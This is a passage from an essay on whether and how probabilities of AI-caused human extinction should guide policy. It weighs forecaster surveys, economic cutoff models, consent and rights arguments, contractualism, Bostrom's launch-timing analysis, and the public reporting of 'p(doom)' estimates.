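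Part of the gap may have come from different expectations about technology. When the superforecasters were told to assume that AI would match human abilities or transform the economy by 2070, their estimate more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%. The reading material may also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four were exactly 5%. But both groups saw the list, and the superforecasters' estimate was still far below 5%.

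Experts' and superforecasters' expectations about technology have since moved much closer together. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that outperforms all but the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. If it does happen, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The two groups also gave nearly identical forecasts of how important AI would be by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts since the previous summer.

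These answers suggest that 0.38% is out of date. If there is an 80% chance of AGI, and half of that chance falls before 2047, then the chance of AGI by 2070 is at least 40%. Multiplying this by the 1.5% extinction risk that superforecasters gave in 2022 on a similar assumption gives an extinction risk of at least 0.6%. This is a rough estimate because the two surveys defined the technology differently and did not ask all the same people.

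A later survey in the same series, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), found that both groups thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050, though such an event could fall far short of extinction. The groups still differ about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About 70% of superforecasters expect it to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree greatly about whether it will kill everyone.

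Forecasters have also struggled with questions about the much nearer future. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine. It can point to records of how often similar events have happened, as an insurer does, or to a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. Neither exists for extinction from AI, so the probabilities rest on personal judgement, and stating that judgement as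 a percentage adds no evidence.

The superforecasters' track record does not solve this problem, because they earned it on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody can show that the same skill applies to extinction. Waiting until 2100 would not settle which group was right either. Extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts, and survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, since they gave it a 99.6% chance and the experts gave it 97%.

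In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. They think that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged as more or less plausible. Their search left out books, blogs and other work without peer review, where much of this debate takes place. Weak support for the claims they reviewed also doesn't show that the risk is low.

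One reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one when they decide. A government that permits a dangerous project has acted as if the risk were low enough. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price makes a related point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Like people estimating the risk of extinction, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Price argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, we have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

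This reply is right that uncertainty doesn't excuse anyone from choosing, but the probability implied by a choice is much vaguer than a forecast. Someone who lets Jones's planner start the AI only has to believe that the yearly risk is below 1.67%, and could believe that without knowing whether it is 1% or 0.001%. A person might also oppose the project because nobody has the right to impose the risk, whatever its size, and that decision doesn't imply a probability.

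The reply can also be misused. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Reflective Altruism, a blog critical of longtermism, objects to what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which someone makes an extraordinary claim, offers little new evidence, and then says that surely it deserves a 1% chance. Since 1% of an enormous loss is still enormous, that modest-sounding number determines the result. The post argues that a probability as high as 1% needs extensive support of its own. The same standard should apply to anyone who confidently says 0.001% to justify going ahead.

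Narayanan and Kapoor still favour responding to the danger, with policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic programmes are a good example, because ordinary pandemics are enough to justify them. A long ban on advanced AI would not meet this standard, because its costs would be high and its main benefit depends on the disputed probability of extinction.

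### Ranges instead of single numbers

Expected utility theory normally handles disagreement about a probability by averaging the estimates. Suppose Jones's planner has log utility and thinks that yearly risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely. To maximize expected utility, the planner would run the AI for about seven and a half years, at a total extinction risk of nearly 11%. It would do almost the same if it *knew* that the yearly risk was 1.5%. Averaging produces a definite plan that suits neither a 1% risk nor a 2% risk, and it hides how little the planner knows.

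Philosophers and economists who find this unsatisfactory use imprecise probabilities. They work with a range of probabilities, as in Sunstein's bounded uncertainty, and recommend an option if it is best for every probability in the range. Jones's planner should start the AI if the yearly risk is between 0.1% and 1%, and refuse if it is between 2% and 5%. If it is between 1% and 2%, the method gives no answer, which accurately reflects the evidence but doesn't help someone who has to decide.

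A cautious planner could settle the choice by assuming the highest probability in the range. The decision then depends on the upper limit, and an upper limit of 2% is no easier to defend than a single estimate of 2%. Agreement about the limits can also give false reassurance if the people choosing them have read the same papers and copied the same earlier figures.

An analyst can instead use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to find the value at which the recommendation changes. Jones does this throughout his papers. The next table compares three published estimates with the cutoffs from his second model for 10% growth. The 5% estimate is the survey figure that also counts permanent disempowerment.

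| Estimate of the risk | γ = 2 (cutoff 4.9%) | γ = 3 (cutoff 1.9%) | γ = 2 and lives twice as long (cutoff 29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| AI experts in 2022: 3% | Go ahead | Stop | Go ahead |
| Machine-learning researchers: 5% | Stop | Stop | Go ahead |

The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods, while the risk in the model occurs once, when society adopts the AI. It still shows when the disagreement between the estimates matters. If AI only makes people richer, the choice between 0.38% and 5% can reverse the decision. If it also doubles their lifespans, all three estimates are far below the cutoff, so the claim about lifespans deserves more scrutiny than the probability.

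Testing inputs one at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together, and no range of inputs will reveal something the model leaves out. Pindyck warned in 2013 that the large computer models used in climate policy create a misleading impression of knowledge and precision. Modellers had to choose a discount rate and a formula for the economic damage from warming, and they had hardly any theory or data on damage at high temperatures. The models still produced exact-looking estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide.

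Pindyck proposed asking experts for rough probabilities of a catastrophic outcome and for its likely size, then using simple calculations in which anyone can see the guesswork. Extinction models are already this simple, since Jones's stopping rule fits on one line. But Jones's average safety budget of 8.1% of GDP looks more exact than it is, because running 10 million simulations adds no evidence for the assumptions behind them.

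## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

In Jones's model, a planner chooses for all of humanity, and nobody can refuse. Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising canal bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike Jones's planner, the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had to decide in August 2025 whether to release the AI model GPT-5.

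Both want to do something useful, and in both cases the possible loss is far greater than the intended gain. Häggström also lists three differences:

- The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe.
- The stakes are much larger with AI. A new model might help many millions of people, but 8 billion lives are at risk instead of four.
- The driver asks the people in the car, while Altman has asked few or none of the people he might endanger.

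Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The last one clearly does, but the other two are less decisive, because an unknown probability might be far below 1%, and larger stakes on both sides could make a gamble better or worse. If everyone in the taxi were dying and the only hospital was across the canal, jumping the bridge might be a good bet, but the driver would still have to ask the passengers first.

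### The rights argument

The objection about consent doesn't depend on whether the gamble is a good one. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Each person has a right that others not expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Anyone who builds a sufficiently dangerous AI system exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. An expected benefit, even to the person at risk, does not replace consent.
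5. So building the system wrongs those people, even if its expected value is positive and even if nobody dies.

*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) supports the first step with a case in which someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The gun does not fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Most people would still say that the player violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of enjoyment for the player could justify the act, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and a court could punish it.

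The fourth step has support in medicine, where a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. The second step depends on the size of the risk, but some developers have themselves called the risk serious. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10–25% in 2023.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also makes a legal version of the argument. It starts from the right to life in human rights treaties, which it treats as the core right from which others derive. Because treaties bind governments, the argument also concerns what a government must do to protect people from the risks a company takes.

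### If everyone had a veto

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a problem with such rights in 1974. If killing someone violates their rights, how small a chance of killing them would still violate those rights? Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why people can't have a right to forbid every risk that others impose on them. You could forbid your neighbours to drive, because they might run you over, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the smoke might harm them. Everyone could block everyone else, which Hansson calls a "society of stalemates".

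Smith describes two problems with the obvious solution, which is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. First, suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the roulette player picks a gun at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. The sleeper's risk is now 1 in 600,000, but the act still seems to violate their rights. Second, suppose a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold is between those two figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, although dumping in the river has a 63% chance of harming somebody.

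Extinction is a more extreme version of the river case, since a one-in-a-million risk that each person might ignore still means 8,000 deaths on average.

The philosopher David McCarthy drops the threshold and says every risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, a dying person may take a stranger's medicine without permission. Smith objects that this makes rights very weak, because wanting toast would have to justify infringing the neighbours' right not to face a tiny risk of fire. Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A toaster starts a fire only if something goes wrong, but a revolver with a bullet in the chamber is working normally when it kills someone.

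These puzzles all involve small risks, so they don't show that people may impose large ones. The blogger Decker draws a stronger conclusion from them in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that since we all endanger others by driving or passing on the flu, anyone who objects to a risk from AI must argue about numbers and has therefore accepted consequentialism. But a person can use numbers without adding up everyone's gains and losses. A speed limit is a number, for example, but a driver can't justify exceeding it by showing that his time is very valuable.

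The veto is still a problem for large risks if a single person can use it, because one objector could stop the other 8 billion people from using a technology they wanted. Häggström agrees that such a veto would amount to a complete ban and looks for a weaker form of consent.

### Votes, payments and fair shares

Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that accepting the risk requires at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his earlier paper, he calls for elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He adds that even a successful AI project would transform work and society so much that it ought to have democratic approval.

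A vote would give the decision far more legitimacy than a company's board can, but it would not satisfy the rights argument. We normally let majorities decide taxes and speed limits, but not whether to expose a minority to a substantial chance of death. A bare majority could leave nearly 4 billion people exposed to a risk they had voted against, a two-thirds majority 2.7 billion, and a 90% majority 800 million. More than 2 billion children could not vote. An election in the United States, where the leading companies are based, would include about 4% of the people at risk.

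Supporters of democracy could reply that people can accept a fair procedure without accepting every result. This supports letting elected governments set ordinary safety rules, which they can change if the rules work badly. It is less convincing for a decision that could cause extinction, which no later government could reverse. Requiring a larger majority would let a smaller group of objectors block the risk, but it would also let them keep everyone else from a possible cure.

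Paying people in advance does not solve the problem either. Accepting a payment is evidence of consent only if people could have refused it and avoided the risk. With extinction, they could avoid the risk only if the project stopped, so each person would again have a veto.

Hansson proposes a rule that needs neither a vote nor a payment. He starts by allowing a person to be exposed to a risk only if *that person* gets a benefit that outweighs it. This would ban driving that endangers others without benefiting them enough, so he lets people exchange risks. I may endanger you by driving if you may do the same to me and we both gain. He then extends the exchange to different kinds of risk, such as pollution from two factories whose products different people use. Finally, he requires a fair division of the gains, because otherwise a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to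 people only slightly better off than they would be outside society. The final rule allows a person to be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

In Jones's first model, with γ = 2, the extinction risk a person should accept depends heavily on their share of the gains. Someone whose income rises tenfold comes out ahead at any risk below 13%, while someone whose income rises by 10% comes out ahead only if the risk is below 1.5%. At a risk of 5%, the same project would be a good bet for the first person and a bad one for the second. Everyone bears the risk when the project launches, but the gains come later, so a promise to share them would need to be enforceable before the launch.

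### Justifying the gamble before and after

Under contractualism, an act is permissible only if it can be justified to each person separately. This can depend on whether people judge the act ex ante, knowing only their chances, or ex post, knowing what happened to them.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the difference between ex ante and ex post contractualism with an example from Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so an ex ante contractualist chooses it. But about 1,000 children will then die, and each of them will have a stronger complaint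 than a child with a paralysed leg would, so an ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine.

Judging a risk before the outcome is known (ex ante) and judging it afterwards (ex post) both have unwelcome results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who benefits from living in a city with cars until a careful driver accidentally kills him. If his complaint after the fact is decisive, nobody may drive. Scanlon favoured ex post judgements in 1998, but he and most other contractualists now prefer ex ante judgements or a mixture of the two.

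Rüger objects that the ex ante approach makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose between letting him kill the one in the weakest box and letting him disfigure the other 25, which would lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, a contractualist will save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weakest one, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures 25. Under the ex ante approach, you should then let him kill, and Rüger sees no reason why hiding who is in each box should make that right.

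*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice as a dilemma, because judging by actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging only by expected outcomes (the ex ante approach) may be no different from cost-benefit analysis. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the ex ante approach also can't explain why society owes anything to the victims of useful but risky activities.

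The two approaches differ less on extinction. With the second vaccine, some children are almost certain to die. With a 10% risk of extinction, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies from it, so an ex post contractualist has to decide how much a merely possible complaint counts. If it counts in full, almost any activity is wrong. If it counts for 10%, it is no stronger than each person's ex ante complaint. In Jones's model, where everyone has the same prospects, a contractualist who discounts the complaint this way will approve the gamble on the same terms as the planner.

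Real people have different prospects, so contractualism gives a different answer from adding up everyone's benefits and harms. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an Amish farmer called Jeb rejects modern technology and expects no benefit from aviation, but he lives under a flight path and falling debris kills him. One reply is that Jeb does benefit from a society that lets people live by their own values, even if this exposes others to small risks. That reply works for falling debris, but a 5% chance of extinction would threaten Jeb's way of life far more than a ban on advanced AI would restrict other people's.

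### Who has most to gain?

Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk than richer ones, because extra income benefits them more and they have less consumption to lose. The table applies the same utility function to the offer of unlimited wealth.

| Present consumption, compared with the US average | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 57% |
| Half | 29% |
| The same | 14% |
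| Twice | 7% |
| Ten times | 1.4% |

A planner who used the American average would therefore take more risk than rich people would accept and less than poor people supposedly would. But the top row is not good evidence about what poor people want. According to the same function, life has no value at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so anyone that poor would accept any risk. Billions of people live on less than that, and they don't generally regard their lives as worthless. The function uses American wage data, which do not show how much people in much poorer countries value their lives.

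Bostrom also observes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are young and secure. He has a formula for the best launch time, which I apply here again assuming that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Someone with ten years left to live does best if the launch happens immediately, at a risk of 50%. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 15 years, until the risk is 23%. The formula understates the difference between young and old because it assumes that a person's chance of dying stays the same every year, when most young people are very unlikely to die soon.

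Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. But he leaves open how the benefits would be divided between countries. In his argument, the poorest people gain most only if the medicine reaches them, and they have very little power to ensure that it does.

In a study he cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated the patients' reluctance to lose time. If people deciding for one patient misjudge what that patient would accept, a planner is unlikely to know what 8 billion people would accept.

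### The people who die during a delay

Bostrom responds to calls for restraint by arguing that refusing to build superintelligence also condemns people to death. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. If he is right, banning it forces a risk on patients, as launching it does on everyone else.

The daily figure is accurate, but it implies a lower death rate than the one in his basic model. Sixty-two million deaths a year are about 0.8% of the world's population. He assumes a constant 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. In reality, the death rate among people alive today will start lower and rise as they age. If it has reached 1.1% by the time of the launch, and the starting risk and safety progress are unchanged, the best wait under his formula is about 21 years instead of nine, and the risk at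 launch is 17% instead of 32%.

Decker goes further than Bostrom and says that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were going to happen anyway. That can't be right, because the same argument would excuse murder. A murder victim would have died eventually, but the murderer takes away the years they had left.

It is harder to say whether letting people die is as bad as risking their lives. Strict consequentialists think it can be, and an ex ante contractualist may also side with the patients. Someone who will die this year without superintelligence, and would probably survive with it, loses almost a whole life if a government bans it. A healthy 20-year-old who faces a 5% risk of dying from superintelligence has a much weaker complaint, measured by expected loss.

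Most people don't think we owe strangers that much, though. Scanlon's principle of rescue requires a slight or moderate sacrifice to prevent something very bad. A 5% chance of death is more than that, and the law does not force anyone to donate a kidney, which is far safer. A patient may take a dangerous experimental drug, but may not force other people to take it. Superintelligence is a harder case because patients can't try it without exposing everyone else to the danger.

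The encyclopedia discusses a case more favourable to Bostrom. Many people would allow a city's ambulances to speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed, since anyone might one day be the patient. But most of them would require a driver who sees a pedestrian in the road to brake, even if the five patients died as a result. We seem willing to accept some deaths from a policy that improves everyone's prospects. Residents can also debate and repeal the ambulance policy.

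Bostrom's comparison to surgery helps explain why a risky launch could be in people's interests, but surgeons need their patients' permission. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Bostrom's paper doesn't recommend a policy, but anyone who based a decision on its estimates would still have to explain who authorized the launch. Delaying the launch would leave most people alive to reconsider, though for the 62 million who die each year, the delay would be as final as a disaster.

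### Do the developers share everyone else's values?

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) argues that the people now making these decisions are unusually badly placed to represent everyone else, because many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, which treats the wellbeing of all sentient beings impartially. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, replacing us with them would maximise total wellbeing. A utilitarian developer might therefore accept a risk of human extinction to bring about a future full of happy AI systems. The essay calls this an "insider threat" and argues that letting such a worldview guide AI would be deeply undemocratic.

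The essay's evidence about what developers believe is thin. The main figures are guesses by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. The essay also lists friendships, marriages and former roles that connect senior staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Those connections don't show that anyone would trade humanity for machines, and the essay includes the caveat that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

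A utilitarian could also reply that counting later generations often makes utilitarianism more cautious than ordinary self-interest, at least if extinction would leave no sentient beings behind. The essay's concern is therefore strongest where developers expect conscious, happy AI systems to outlive humans.

The essay recommends a different moral theory, Eigenism, in which people give more weight to those they are closely connected to. This may describe how parents feel about their children, but it seems a poor guide for a few thousand employees whose work affects billions of strangers. The rights argument would apply to these employees whatever theory they held, just as a taxi driver with ordinary values still needs permission from the passengers before jumping the bridge.

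### What would people agree to?

Decker believes everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks that an average person, asked what risk of an AI catastrophe would be worth a 1,000-year life, would dismiss the question as crazy rather than name even 1%. Both are guessing, and each may be right about some people.

Opinion polls give Häggström some support. He cites a 2023 report on American attitudes to AI smarter than humans and a 2025 report that the British public wanted stricter rules than its government did. He concludes that a silent majority, at least in the West, would like to slow the race to superintelligence. But wanting to slow down doesn't mean refusing every risk. Someone could favour a ten-year delay and then accept a 1% chance of extinction in return for a cure for ageing. Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction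 would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, not what risk they would take for a benefit, so their surveys don't settle this either.

A more useful poll would describe the benefit, say who would receive it, and ask for the highest risk each person would accept, including zero. It would also offer the option of a later, safer launch, since many people might refuse a gamble today that they would take in 20 years. The average answer would not establish consent. If the median was 2%, half of the public would still reject a 2% risk. And if a quarter of people refused any added risk, a project with even a tiny added risk could not win 90% support.

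## Should such models be used in public debate?

Economists can use Jones's model in private to calculate how much extinction risk a gain would justify and learn which assumptions drive the answer. Publishing the answer as guidance also affects what other people believe and feel entitled to do, including people who read only the headline.

Keeping such calculations private is also risky, because an AI company could work out a cutoff and act on it without outsiders being able to check the assumptions. The juries that punished carmakers for analysing risks gave companies a reason to hide such work or not do it. The practical question is therefore how to publish these results and explain what they mean.

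### A minister's lecture

Andrew Leigh was an Australian government minister when he gave his Treasury lecture on extinction at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. He defended cost-benefit analysis even though he knew that nobody can calculate the odds of extinction the way insurers calculate the odds of a house fire.

Much of Leigh's case doesn't depend on estimating the probability of extinction. A company keeps most of the profit from building a more capable AI system, but it shares the benefit of making AI safer with its rivals and with people not yet born. Markets will therefore produce too much capability and too little protection. Governments have a similar problem, because voters rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen. Leigh wants officials who judge a new technology by its effect on productivity to also consider its effect on the yearly risk of extinction.

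Leigh also told his audience that Jones's "baseline selfish calibration", which gives no weight to future generations, supports spending more than 8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI. But Jones's main case gives 15.8%. Leigh's figure matches the average of Jones's simulations, 8.1%, which depends on ranges that Jones chose without data. Correcting the apparent error in the units reduces the best budget in the main case to zero.

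Leigh is a trained economist who was summarizing a paper he admired, so someone can leave out a number's assumptions without being careless about the subject or wanting to mislead. His argument about incentives still holds after the correction, but the budget does not. He ended by saying that economics alone could not answer whether humanity can become more powerful without becoming reckless.

### Counting the zeros

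The economist Justin Wolfers used the same tools in newsletter columns in September 2026. In the first, he asked how much people would pay to prevent an AI apocalypse. In the second, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), he answered a question about whether slowing AI down would mean losing America's enormous bet on it. He said it would, and that Americans should get more comfortable with losing. He argued that the investment is worth only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible costs and benefits of very powerful AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

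A quintillion dollars is $125 million for each person alive, more than 12 times Jones's value per life, so the total must include something besides the deaths of people alive today. Wolfers doesn't need a total that large. At $10 million per life, a 1% risk to Americans alone is worth $34 trillion, which exceeds the trillions that investors might lose. But he puts the same enormous numbers on AI's benefits, which he thinks could include longer lives and far less drudgery. His comparison therefore shows that investors' losses should carry little weight, but not whether a particular safeguard is worth the benefits it would delay.

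When his producer asked how society should share the gains, Wolfers replied that this was an ethical question, on which his PhD gave him no additional authority. He was unusually clear about where an economist's expertise stops, but ethical judgments enter the calculation earlier than he suggested. The size of the loss already depends on whether future people count and whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. A reader who thinks ethics begins only when the gains are shared out may mistake the quintillions for an economic finding.

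### "More than 10%"

A much larger audience heard a probability of extinction that was not based on a model. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment science), agreed and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Another researcher, Samuel Marks, said that the most senior employees were generally the most worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks was speaking for himself and not for the company.

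Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% under one wording and 10% under another. These statements concern different events:

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | Above 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Possibly the next few years | None given |
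| 2022 survey | Extinction or similarly severe outcomes | None | 5% or 10% |

Coverage of Hubinger's claim soon dropped or changed its details. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omitted the ten-year limit. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an essay warning against giving the number too much authority, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030.

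That mistake would change the decision in Jones's first model. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and at that rate a planner with log utility runs the AI for 35 years. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, and at that rate the same planner never runs the AI.

Critics then questioned motives, suspecting the AI companies of exaggerating how powerful their products were in order to attract investors and favourable regulation. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public in June, at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Coxon, who left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying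 distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

The warning's most prominent opponent also had interests at stake. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as part of a "doom loop" of fear. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its AI, and the two sides were in court.

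None of this shows whether 10% is too high or too low. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings impossible to validate, but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Those people have good evidence about what the models can do, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on how people respond and on systems nobody has built.

### Is a number worse than a vague warning?

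Several critics object to putting a percentage on the risk of extinction. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that giving a probability implies expertise, and that no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Wright (2026) makes the same complaint in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* about "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for such estimates.

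In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) explains how a sincere estimate can still mislead. Among people used to stating their beliefs as percentages, "20%" may mean little more than "unlikely but far from impossible". But most listeners know percentages from weather forecasts and surgery, where someone has followed a known procedure. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of disappearing, and later admitted to guessing, you would feel deceived even if the guess was honest. An economic model can make this worse, because it applies real mathematics to the guess.

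The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what forecasts of the probability of extinction are supposed to achieve. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. Similarly, people cannot work out which safeguard to build from a probability of extinction alone. Harford sees more promise in a project that forecasts smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, because people can check those forecasts. Even if they proved accurate, they would be limited evidence about the largest disaster.

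Avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem, though. Coxon's "could kill us all" could mean a chance of one in a million or one in two, and readers will supply their own figure. Shendruk's mistake is easy to catch only because Hubinger stated a probability and a time limit.

An example in the mathematician Timothy Gowers's *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) shows both the benefit and the danger of precision. He describes the case for a new institute that will apply mathematics to AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, but if it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer is about 800,000. Anyone can find and fix that ambiguity. But the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the institute's work could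 reduce the risk by that much. No one has measured how far it would, and the figure of eight million lives makes that easy to overlook.

### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

Bostrom writes that his paper on when to launch superintelligence considers only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause". If anyone objects to the paper's apparent support for an early launch, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring what one moral view implies, but others can still cite the paper as a reason to hurry.

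Häggström also blames Bostrom for the order of his research, because the analysis that Bostrom postponed might never appear if advanced AI kills everyone soon. Häggström fears that policymakers will use the paper as it stands, and particularly that it will encourage Dario Amodei.

Häggström had already complained about Bostrom's influence when Bostrom's calculations favoured caution, so his objection to setting policy by multiplication is not just a dislike of the latest result. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking that literally.

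Bostrom replies that philosophers routinely work out the consequences of views they don't fully accept. His earlier papers, which focused on the enormous number of possible future people, were just as partial, and he asks whether his critics would condemn those papers too.

This is a good defence of doing the calculation, since a rule against publishing partial analyses would eliminate most of moral philosophy and every model discussed so far. It is a weaker defence of how the paper presents its results. The title mentions "existing people", but many readers won't realize that this excludes any wish those people have for humanity to continue. The comparison with surgery and the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" also sound like advice to humanity, but neither includes the condition that makes it true. Bostrom could have included that condition in the sentences people were most likely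 to repeat, without changing any equations.

We cannot tell from the text whether Bostrom wanted deniability, and his intent matters less than how people will read the paper. Häggström refers to its "policy recommendations", although the paper says it makes none. If a mathematician who has followed Bostrom's work for years reads it that way, a hurried official probably will too.

### Who gains authority from a calculation?

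In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders don't trust their judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Its cost-benefit methods became more uniform as railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more openly on their own discretion.

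On this account, a calculation can restrain experts as well as empower them. A company opposed to a dam could hire its own engineers to challenge the forecast of how much freight the river would carry. Extinction models restrain experts less, because the decisive inputs are personal judgements. An opponent can only offer a different judgement, so the argument tends to turn into a dispute over whose opinion deserves respect.

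In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars had shaped the study of existential risk around its own hopes for technology and a narrow set of moral theories, including total utilitarianism. They wanted a wider range of methods and far more democratic involvement in deciding which risks to run. If they are right, a formula may hide a disagreement about values that the public should settle.

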